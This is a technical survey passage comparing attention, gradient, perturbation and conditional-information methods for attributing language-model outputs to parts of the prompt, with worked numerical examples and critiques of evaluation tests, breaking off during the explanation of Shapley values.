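# Attention, gradient, perturbation and conditional-information explanations of autoregressive language models: redundancy, stability, context and cost

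## What do these explanations explain, and how are they compared?

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Chatbots, coding assistants and search tools that answer in prose run on such models. Context attribution is the attempt to identify which parts of the earlier text led to a given piece of output. A developer may use it to look for the line that a model misread, or a security team to look for an instruction that an attacker planted in a retrieved web page.

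Many methods exist for explaining a model's predictions, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks from across machine learning. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order of importance.

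The model's side of the matter is simple to write down. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the last step of the computation, in which the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Software then picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts. It conditions on every earlier token, whether or not that token affected the prediction, so it doesn't help with attribution.

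In practice, a prompt is rarely one piece of writing. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, split a modern prompt into system instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memory of earlier exchanges, the current state of the user or the task, and the user's request, which software then joins into one sequence. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) points out that in an agent, a model that calls tools in a loop, this sequence keeps changing as tool output and new observations come in. Repetition is to be expected, because templates restate instructions and a search engine asked for five passages may well return two with the same fact.

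### One prompt, five units

Take a small prompt of this kind:

- Instruction: "Answer with a year."
- Passage 1: "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened on 19 March 1932."
- Passage 2: "Crowds came out in March 1932 for the opening of Sydney's harbour bridge."
- Passage 3: "The arch of the bridge spans 503 metres."
- Question: "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?"

The model answers "1932". Each of the five lines is a *context unit*, a piece of the prompt that receives one score. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) allows units of any size from a word to a document, and mostly uses sentences. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) defends sentences as a compromise, because the number of possible subsets becomes very large with tokens, and useful detail may be lost with paragraphs. Passage 2 is a *copy* of passage 1 for this question, since it states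 the same year in other words.

The *target* is the output being explained. It can be the whole next-token distribution, one token, or the log-probability of a complete answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. One target can change while another stays the same. For example, if deleting passage 3 lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.95 to 0.93, the distribution changes but the answer is still "1932".

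The choice of target also affects how well a method works. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tried to determine whether answers came from retrieved passages or the model's memory by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages. They scored the comparison by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It averaged 0.79 when measured at the one disputed token, while two versions measured over the whole sentence reached 0.70 and 0.67.

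An *attribution score* is the number that a method gives each unit for its part in the target. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a distinction that helps clarify what a high score should mean. Corroborative attribution looks for units that support the output, while contributive attribution looks for units that caused it. Passages 1 and 2 both corroborate "1932", even if the model took the year from only one of them or from neither. If the model had misread passage 3 and answered "503", passage 3 would have caused the answer, but nothing in the prompt would corroborate it. The methods compared here all aim to measure contribution, or at least some form of reliance.

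They differ in what they observe:

- Attention methods read the internal weights with which the network mixes information from earlier positions into later ones.
- Gradient methods take derivatives, which give the rate at which the target changes under tiny changes to the numerical representation of each input token.
- Perturbation methods delete or mask units, run the model again and record what happens to the target.
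- Conditional-information methods estimate statistical dependence, that is, how much a unit tells about the output once the other units are known.

### Four axes

**Redundancy.** If a method gives passages 1 and 2 a score of 0.3 each, a reader could take them for two independent pieces of evidence, even when both state the same fact. The simplest measure is credit per copy, which tracks each copy's score and their sum as the fact appears once, twice and then five times. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use an index called Dup-Split, which they describe in words as the degree to which credit fragments across duplicates instead of staying on one representative. They treat lower values as better, which is already a judgement, because it isn't clear why one of two equally good sources should take all the credit.

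**Stability.** Reorder the passages or reword one of them, check that the answer is still "1932", and compare the scores before and after. The check matters: Sengupta and colleagues count only such output-preserving changes, so that a shift in the scores cannot be put down to a shift in the answer. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s rank before and after (this form assumes no ties). Say that a method produces these scores, and that the harmless change is to swap the order of passages 1 and 2:

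| Unit | Score before | Rank | Score after | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Passage 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.14 | 3 | 1 |
| Passage 2 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.31 | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| Passage 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. This suggests close agreement, even though the score of passage 1 has more than halved. If we rank only the three passages, the same swap gives $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. The coefficient therefore depends on how many low-scoring units the prompt contains, so values from prompts of different sizes are hard to compare.

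Top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scored units that stay in the top k, can also mislead because it depends on k. The top-2 overlap here is one half, but the top-5 overlap of a five-unit prompt is always 1.

A ranking may also be stable but wrong. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods on a model before and after training it on some of the facts in the prompts. On Llama 3 8B, TokenShapley had the most consistent ranking but came last when they tested whether each method's top-ranked unit was necessary and sufficient for a correct answer.

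**Context awareness.** This term covers three separate properties: the size of unit a method can score, whether it registers interactions between units, and whether it separates the effect of the context from knowledge stored in the weights. Interactions matter because deleting either of two passages alone may have no effect, while deleting both removes the fact. Stored knowledge matters because a model has probably seen the opening year of a famous bridge in training, so it may still answer "1932" when every passage is deleted. Trinh and colleagues stress that a score near zero can then mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that it is relevant but the model had already learned the fact.

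**Inference cost** is naturally measured in model passes, where a pass is one run of the model over a prompt. Leave-one-out deletes each unit of the prompt in turn and needs a pass for every unit, whereas attention weights come from a pass that the model makes anyway. Gradient methods also need memory to store intermediate results. Access to the model matters too. Sengupta and colleagues note that commercial models behind an interface typically expose neither the internal signals that attention methods use nor the full likelihoods that standard removal tests need.

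### The ratings under test

Sengupta and colleagues rate the families with a tick or a cross on four headings close to these axes. They also propose their own method, RISE, whose score is a unit's conditional mutual information with the output as a share of the total over all units. Their verdicts are these:

| Method | Aware of redundancy | Stable | Context-level | Inference-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
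| Attention | no | no | no | yes |
| Gradients | no | no | no | yes |
| Perturbation | no | no | yes | no |
| RISE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A further row covers mechanistic probing, which explains a model's internal parts and not the context.

Some of these claims look doubtful even before detailed testing. The table sets no threshold for how high $\rho$ must be for a method to count as stable, and RISE ranks last of three methods on rank stability in one of the paper's own result tables. The experiments use attention and perturbation as baselines but not gradients, so the crosses for gradients rest on argument and earlier literature.

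The context-level column also needs interpretation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention and gradients as baselines at this level, summing average attention weights over the tokens of each source and taking the size of the gradient for each source. Both families can therefore score a passage, so the cross can be right only if it means that these scores are not meaningful, which is harder to establish.

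### Faithfulness, and why there is no answer key

Faithfulness underlies all four axes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. It differs from plausibility. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and convincing and still miss what influenced the output. For our prompt, "The model took the year from passage 1" is highly plausible but may be false.

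Anyone with a model's weights can print every number in its computation, but there is no agreed rule for turning those numbers into a statement like "passage 1 caused this output". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) notes that faithfulness itself has no universally accepted formal definition. Researchers therefore use proxies, mostly tests that remove units and observe how the output changes.

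The proxies can disagree even on our small prompt. Let the question stay in place throughout, and let the probability of "1932" be as follows (the numbers are invented):

- 0.95 with the instruction and at least one of passages 1 and 2;
- 0.60 with one of those passages but no instruction, because the model may then open with a full sentence;
- 0.50 with the instruction but neither passage, because the model half remembers the date.

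The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests favor different explanations when one names passage 1 and the other names the instruction. The sufficiency test keeps only the named unit and measures how much probability is lost, with a smaller loss being better. It favors passage 1, which alone gives 0.60, a loss of 0.35, over the instruction, which alone gives 0.50, a loss of 0.45. The comprehensiveness test deletes the named unit, and a larger loss is better. It favors the instruction, because deleting it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, while deleting passage 1 leaves the probability at 0.95, since passage 2 still carries the year.

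Shanklin and colleagues consider these two tests and a third, infidelity, which measures the squared error between the changes that the scores predict and the changes that occur. They prove that any two of the three can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. They attribute this to choices that the general notion leaves open, not to a broken test, and think these choices have to be settled by how the explanation will be used. For example, a bank that must tell a rejected applicant its principal reasons needs a different kind of explanation from an engineer looking for a bug.

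Removal tests also favour methods that themselves work by removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out is optimal by construction when the test deletes the single top-ranked unit. Their own method, ContextCite, fits a linear model to the outputs under random deletions. A common test, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well a method's scores predict the effect of random deletions. ContextCite came first on this test for all nine pairings of model and dataset in the main comparison by Trinh and colleagues, who caution that such tests favour methods built on the same assumptions.

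Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition, which requires that scores predict the effects of interventions and that training has prepared the model for the inputs those interventions create. Removing one passage from a prompt probably doesn't cause this problem, but removing a verb from a sentence is more likely to.

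Researchers can check attribution methods against a known truth when they build that truth into the model. *WOMBAT* (2026) does this with hand-constructed networks for molecules, where the parts that matter are known from the design, but it acknowledges that the truth is unknown in real applications. For actual language models, the closest equivalent is the protocol of Abbas and colleagues. They replace a value everywhere in the retrieved passages, say 1932 with 1958, and ask the question again. The model used the context if it answers "1958" and its memory if it still answers "1932". Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory.

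This is a real measurement, but its result depends on choices such as how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the dates were two to five years apart and 16.3% when they were 120 to 200 years apart. The protocol is also coarser than attribution. It shows whether the answer depends on what the passages say about the date, but not how much each passage contributes, because the edit changes passages 1 and 2 together. Editing only one would make the passages contradict each other, and the model would then be answering a different prompt.

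## How do attention and gradient methods score the context?

In their plain forms, attention and gradient methods leave the prompt unchanged and use numbers from inside the network. Neither scores a passage directly, so researchers have to combine a very large set of numbers into one score per unit, and how they do this can change which unit scores highest.

### From attention weights to one score per unit

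Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with several attention heads in each. Within a head, every position in the text has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys up to that point, and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},\qquad o=\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

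Here $q$ is the current query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value at position $i$, $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and $o$ is the head's output. The fraction is the softmax, and $\lambda_i$ is the attention weight. For example, at the position just before the answer to the bridge question, the scaled comparisons might be 4 for "1932" in passage 1, 2 for "503" in passage 3 and 0 for "year" in the instruction. If the prompt contained no other tokens, the weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The weights always sum to 1, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens, and two equally good matches split the weight between them.

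Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of positions has 1,024 attention weights. The usual way to reduce them to one score per unit is to sum each head's weights over the unit's tokens, average over the tokens of the answer, and then average over all heads and layers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses this method as a baseline. Summing favours long units. A passage of 40 tokens with a weight of 0.005 each scores 0.2, while a line of five tokens with 0.02 each scores 0.1. If we took the mean per token instead, the line would score higher.

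Averaging over layers also treats a late layer as if it still mixed the original tokens, when in fact it mixes the outputs of earlier layers. Attention rollout is a correction for this from 2020. It follows the weights down through the stack by multiplying the layers' attention matrices:

$$R=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\left(A^{(\ell)}+I\right)$$

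$A^{(\ell)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each position's content forward unchanged.

A two-layer example shows the effect. In layer 1, the word "open" at the end of the question puts 0.9 of its attention on "1932" in passage 1 and 0.1 on itself, while every other position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the final position puts 0.8 on "open" and 0.2 on "1932", so the last layer alone ranks "open" above "1932". Rollout gives "1932" a score of $0.1+0.4\times0.45=0.28$ and "open" a score of $0.4\times0.55=0.22$, with the remaining 0.5 on the final position itself. The order reverses because nearly half of the weight on "open" traces back to "1932", which also receives some weight directly.

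Another refinement, from 2020, multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 therefore contributes less (0.06) than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 (0.2). *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method.

### Where the weights mislead

The simplest problem, which that last calculation shows, is that a high weight means little if the value vector behind it is close to zero. Accounting for the vector's length only partly fixes this, since a long vector can point in a direction that later layers don't use, or another head can cancel it. Huang and Chan (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In one test, they froze the original prompt's attention pattern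 and blanked out tokens, so that only the content carried by the tokens could change the output. Several methods consistently beat raw attention there, which they take as a sign that some words with high weights have little effect on the output.

The mixing of tokens is harder to undo. After the first layer, each position holds a blend of tokens, so a weight on the position of "open" may reflect information from "1932". Rollout treats the blend as proportional to the attention weights and leaves out the feed-forward blocks between attention steps, which transform each position in ways the attention weights don't capture.

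The attention weights in a head must sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. In many models, much of the weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If that token gets 0.7, only 0.3 is left for all the others. Software that counts it as part of the opening instruction may then rank the instruction first in prompt after prompt. Leaving the token out and rescaling the other weights is an easy fix, but that choice also affects the scores.

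Doubts of this kind led to a dispute in 2019. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount it, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that they could often change the weights considerably without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that the weights predicted the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation. They also objected that changing the weights for one input at a time, while leaving the rest of the model alone, is not a fair test, because a network learns its attention together with everything else. All three groups studied small classifiers rather than large generative models, so their results don't settle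 the question for chatbots. The two positions are compatible if the weights contain a usable signal mixed with a lot of noise.

### AT2: learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), starts from that possibility. The earlier ContextCite work found averaged attention accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. One reason may be that heads serve different functions, while averaging weights them all equally. In one AT2 example, a report of an American football game gives a player's three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards, and Phi-3.5-mini answers that the shortest was 21 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 puts high weights on exactly those three numbers in the report, while two other heads put high weights on words that seem unrelated to the question.

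AT2 gives each head a coefficient instead:

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to unit $i$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient. Setting every coefficient to the same value brings back averaged attention.

AT2 learns the coefficients $\theta$ by removing context tokens and measuring the effect. For each removal, it hides a random subset of the context tokens, half of them on average, by blocking attention to them in every layer and head. It then records the probability of a sentence that the model had originally written. The sum of the scores $w_i$ over the visible tokens predicts this probability, and training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the correlation between the predictions and the recorded probabilities, after a transformation that stretches probabilities near 0 and 1.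 ContextCite also fits a surrogate model, but it fits a new one for every prompt, while AT2 fits one for all prompts. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 model passes, for each language model and training set.

The evaluation covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries (CNN DailyMail) and three question-answering sets (Hotpot QA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO), with 400 examples from each. A further test on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, scored sentences in the model's intermediate reasoning as well as in the context. The two measures were the linear datamodeling score and the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-scored units.

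AT2 beat averaged attention and a gradient baseline throughout. It performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each prompt, which needed 32 or more removals per prompt to match it. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned on a generic set of instructions (Dolly 15k) worked about as well as those learned on the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

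AT2 is trained to predict the effects of removals, and both measures evaluate how well a method does this, so a separate experiment on Hotpot QA is more persuasive. Each question in this dataset needs two passages, and most of the others are distractors. For 4,000 questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Answers improved more with passages selected by AT2 than with those selected by averaged attention or a 32-removal surrogate.

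AT2 doesn't fix every problem with attention, because its coefficients are the same for every prompt. If a head copies facts in one prompt and tracks punctuation in another, AT2 gives it the same coefficient in both.

### Gradients and saturation

Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. For a target $F$, say the logit of "1932", the gradient with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of token $i$ is

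$$g_i=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass, a computation that runs from the output back to the input, gives the gradient $g_i$ for every token. The *gradient norm* is the length of $g_i$. It measures sensitivity and has no sign, so a token that works against the answer can score as highly as one that supports it. *Input times gradient* multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and sums the products. The result is a linear estimate of how much $F$ changes when the token's embedding replaces an embedding of zeros.

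Papers use the same names for slightly different formulas, which can give very different scores. For a token with embedding $(2,-1)$ and gradient $(0.5, 1)$, the gradient norm is 1.12. Multiplying the two vectors elementwise gives 1 and −1, which sum to 0, so the token seems irrelevant. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the length of the vector of products, which is 1.41. A passage's score is the sum of its token scores, which has the same bias towards long units as before.

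A gradient only describes tiny changes, so it can miss a token that matters a great deal. The standard example is

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the output is 1, all of it due to $x$, yet the gradient is 0. Input times gradient is $2\times0=0$ as well. This is called saturation: the input has already had its full effect, and a little more or less of it makes no difference.

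*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, where $2\alpha<1$, and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This equals $f(2)-f(0)$, because the scores of integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

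Language models can saturate at the output as well. If only two answers were possible, the gradient of the log-probability would contain the factor $1-p$, which is 0.05 when the model is 95% sure and 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure. This factor shrinks every token's score by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ranking. Saturation deeper in the network is a bigger problem because it can push one token's score close to zero without affecting another's.

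### What is an empty text?

The score of 1 depended on the baseline. If we had started from 1.5, the whole path would have been flat and the score would have been 0. Starting from −1, where $f$ equals −1, would have given a score of 2. For images, the baseline is often a black picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Common choices are a vector of zeros, the embedding of a padding token (a filler that makes inputs equally long) and the average of all embeddings. Each reflects a different assumption about what the model would do without the context.

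The points between the baseline and the input are also a problem because they don't correspond to words. Halfway from a zero vector to the embedding of "1932", for example, the network has to process an input that never occurred in training. One published variant replaces the straight line with a path through points close to real words. Liu and colleagues add that the attention sink distorts the gradients near a zero baseline, which they think probably contributes to the weak results of integrated gradients in their tests.

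The results for gradient methods vary a lot. The tests blanked out the highest-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and combined the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct next token into one number, where larger is better. On LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word depends on the whole passage, integrated gradients scored 0.69 with LLaMA-3.2 3B, compared with 1.12 for input times gradient and 0.23 for randomly assigned scores. With Gemma-3 4B on German-English translation, integrated gradients scored highest of all the methods.

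### Jacobian Scopes: explaining more than one token

The gradients so far explain a single number, such as one logit. That is awkward when many continuations are acceptable, as in translation, where the logit of one arbitrary word may tell us little. Liu and colleagues extend the gradient norm to other targets. They write $y$ for the model's final internal vector, from which it computes all the logits, and $J_t$ for the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The score of token $t$ is

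$$\lVert v^{\top}J_t\rVert_2,$$

where the choice of the direction $v$ determines what the score explains. It still takes only one backward pass.

*Semantic Scope* uses the direction that raises the logit of one token, so it is the same as the ordinary gradient norm. In one example with LLaMA-3.2 1B, it attributed the prediction that a person was a "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

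*Fisher Scope* measures each token's influence on the whole next-token distribution. A natural measure of change in a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the unchanged prompt is therefore 0 for every token, so a plain gradient method cannot distinguish between tokens. Fisher Scope uses second-order information instead. It finds the direction in which a small movement of $y$ increases the divergence fastest, which the model's output probabilities determine exactly, and measures how far each token can push $y$ in that direction.

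*Temperature Scope* uses the direction of $y$ itself. Increasing the norm of $y$ sharpens the distribution by scaling up all the logits, so this score reflects each token's influence on the model's confidence.

The comparison used six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1,000 passages from each of the two datasets. In 10 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the better of Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and input times gradient. Of the other two pairings, one was inconclusive and integrated gradients won the other.

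Fisher and Temperature Scope improve on the older gradient methods, but mostly by small margins. With LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, both scored 1.32, compared with 1.28 for input times gradient and 1.30 for Semantic Scope, which is the old gradient norm. The gap was largest with the Qwen models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Temperature Scope scored 1.86 and Semantic Scope 1.68.

The ranking also depends on what replaces the blanked tokens. The main test used zero vectors, and a second version used padding tokens. For translation on Gemma-3 4B, Temperature Scope was the worst of the five real methods with zero vectors and the best with padding tokens. A single removal test is therefore weak evidence for ranking gradient methods, at least when their scores are this close.

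### Grad-ELLM: multiplying attention by gradients

Attention weights show how much of each value vector a head passes on, while gradients can show whether the target responds to it. Grad-ELLM, the method of Huang and Chan, multiplies the two. Within a layer, the score of token $i$ is

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial F}{\partial o_c}$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors. If the target doesn't respond to what a token contributes, the sum is close to 0 however high the attention weight, so this deals with the problem of unused value vectors. The ReLU discards tokens that lower the target's logit. The total then adds up several layers. In the later ones, $i$ refers to a position and no longer to a pure token, so the mixing problem remains.

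Huang and Chan also replace the softmax weights with the raw comparisons, rescaled so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, because the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens. In the bridge example, the comparisons of 4, 2 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so "503" gets half the weight of "1932" instead of about an eighth. This spreads the scores more widely, but the model did not use these weights to produce its output.

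Their more important contribution may be about testing. Two popular tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, avoid all-or-nothing deletions by treating each score as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, blanks the others, and measures how well the next-token distribution survives. Soft-NC removes tokens with those probabilities and measures how far the distribution moves. A method with higher scores on average therefore keeps more of the text in Soft-NS, and removes more of it in Soft-NC, whether or not it has found the right words. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the results were these:

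| Scores from | Expected words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing (a perturbation method) | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers beat every established method in this table, so the test is clearly measuring something other than faithfulness.

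The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen to make their average equal a fixed value $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. If $\pi$ is 0.6, $\alpha=0.5$ turns them into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The order stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

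The corrected tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets of sentiment, yes/no questions and open-ended writing. No method was clearly best on the corrected Soft-NS. On the corrected Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM had the highest average for both models, scoring 0.919 on one (the runner-up scored 0.887) and 0.520 on the other (the runner-up scored 0.517).

The first lead comes from a single dataset, the yes/no questions of BoolQ, which produced far larger values than the rest and on which Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly behind plain last-layer attention at 0.57. The second lead is too small to mean much, especially because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model using results from these same tests.

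Even after the correction, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. The model may need most of the text to do the task at all, or the methods may rank their top words in the wrong order. Huang and Chan do not settle which explanation is correct.

### HETA: adding curvature and masking

HETA combines more ingredients than any of the methods above. Its score for token $i$ is

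$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is an attention rollout along paths that end at the token being explained, weighted by the length of the value vectors, and it sums to 1 over the prompt. $S_i$ measures curvature, using the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with the token present and with it masked. Computing $I_i$ requires a masked run for each token, so HETA is partly a perturbation method. HETA sets $\beta=\gamma=0.5$ by default.

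Pramanik and colleagues justify the curvature term by pointing out that gradients fail in flat regions. They argue that integrated gradients can fail too, using the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ with a baseline of $(-1,-1)$ and an input of $(0,0)$. The function is 0 along the whole path, so the scores are 0 as well, although moving the input to $(2.1,0)$ would raise the output to 0.1. But a score of 0 seems right here, because the output is the same at the input and the baseline and there is no difference to attribute.

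Second derivatives wouldn't help here anyway, because a flat function's second derivatives are also 0. The same is true of the saturation example at $x=2$, where only masking would show that the input matters. Second derivatives don't help in their smooth example, $\log(1+e^z)$, either, since at $z=-5$ the first derivative is 0.00669 and the second is 0.00665. They may still capture interactions between tokens, but these examples don't show that they compensate for a vanished gradient.

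HETA's reported results are very strong but hard to accept as they stand. Pramanik and colleagues tested it on four models, from Qwen2.5 3B to Llama-3.1 70B. With GPT-J 6B on a test of long-range dependencies, HETA reached a Soft-NC of 10.3, while the next-best method reached 2.05. These results come from the uncorrected tests, so a difference in average scores could account for part of the gap. The scale is also unclear, because Soft-NS as Huang and Chan define it cannot exceed 1, but HETA's values go up to 2.60.

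Another test used 2,000 texts that each join an irrelevant story segment to a science passage containing the answer. The measure is the share of the total score on the relevant words of the science passage minus the share on the story. Two shares of the same total cannot differ by more than 1, but HETA's results range from 4.25 to 5.10, so either the definition or the numbers must be wrong.

An intervention test uses neither measure. For 2,000 examples, Pramanik and colleagues replaced the internal contributions of high-ranked tokens with those from a reference run, and compared each method's ranking with the effect on the correct token's log-probability. The rank correlation on GPT-J was 0.78 for HETA, 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for gradients. Without the attention factor $M_i$, HETA's correlation fell to 0.53, so attention seems to add something that curvature and masking lack.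 Causal tracing, which ranks tokens using interventions alone, reached only 0.62, and it isn't obvious why a mixture of other signals should predict the effects of interventions better than interventions do.

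## How do perturbation methods score the context?

Perturbation methods change the prompt and measure what happens to the answer. They don't need the network's internal signals, only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Most of them follow the same procedure:

1. Split the context into units, such as sentences.
2. Remove or mask some of the units and leave the question in place.
3. Run the model on the changed prompt and record the log-probability of the original answer.
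4. Repeat with other units missing, and turn the changes into one score per unit.

### Why the answer stays fixed

In step 3, software appends the original answer to the shortened prompt, and the model computes the probability of each answer token instead of writing a new answer. A new answer would be harder to compare with the original. Without passage 1, the model might write "The bridge opened in 1932" instead of "1932", and we would need a second measure to judge the size of the change. Rescoring the original answer also detects changes in probability that are too small to change the text. It is faster too, because the model can process all the tokens of a known answer in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes.

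Rescoring follows only one answer, so if the probability of "1932" falls to 0.20, we don't learn which answer took its place. Longer answers also have lower total log-probabilities, so *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* divides the total by the number of tokens.

Another problem arises when we explain one sentence of a longer answer, because the earlier sentences also stay in place when we remove a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that mentions a person born in 1990, and the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence of the answer, so the source may get almost no credit for it.

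### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and surrogates

*Leave-one-out* removes a single unit $c_i$ from the context $C$ and keeps everything else:

$$s_i=\log p(Y\mid C,Q)-\log p(Y\mid C\setminus c_i,\,Q)$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $Q$ the question. A negative score means that the unit made the answer less likely.

Suppose a prompt has two passages, A and B, and the probability of the answer is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. To keep the arithmetic simple, we score changes in probability instead of log-probability. Removing A lowers the probability by $0.9-0.3=0.6$, and removing B lowers it by $0.9-0.5=0.4$. These scores sum to 1.0, although the two passages together raise the probability by only 0.8. This happens because the passages together add 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and leave-one-out includes that 0.2 in both scores.

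The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, avoids the double counting. It adds the units one at a time, records how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. For $n$ units and an output $f$, this gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

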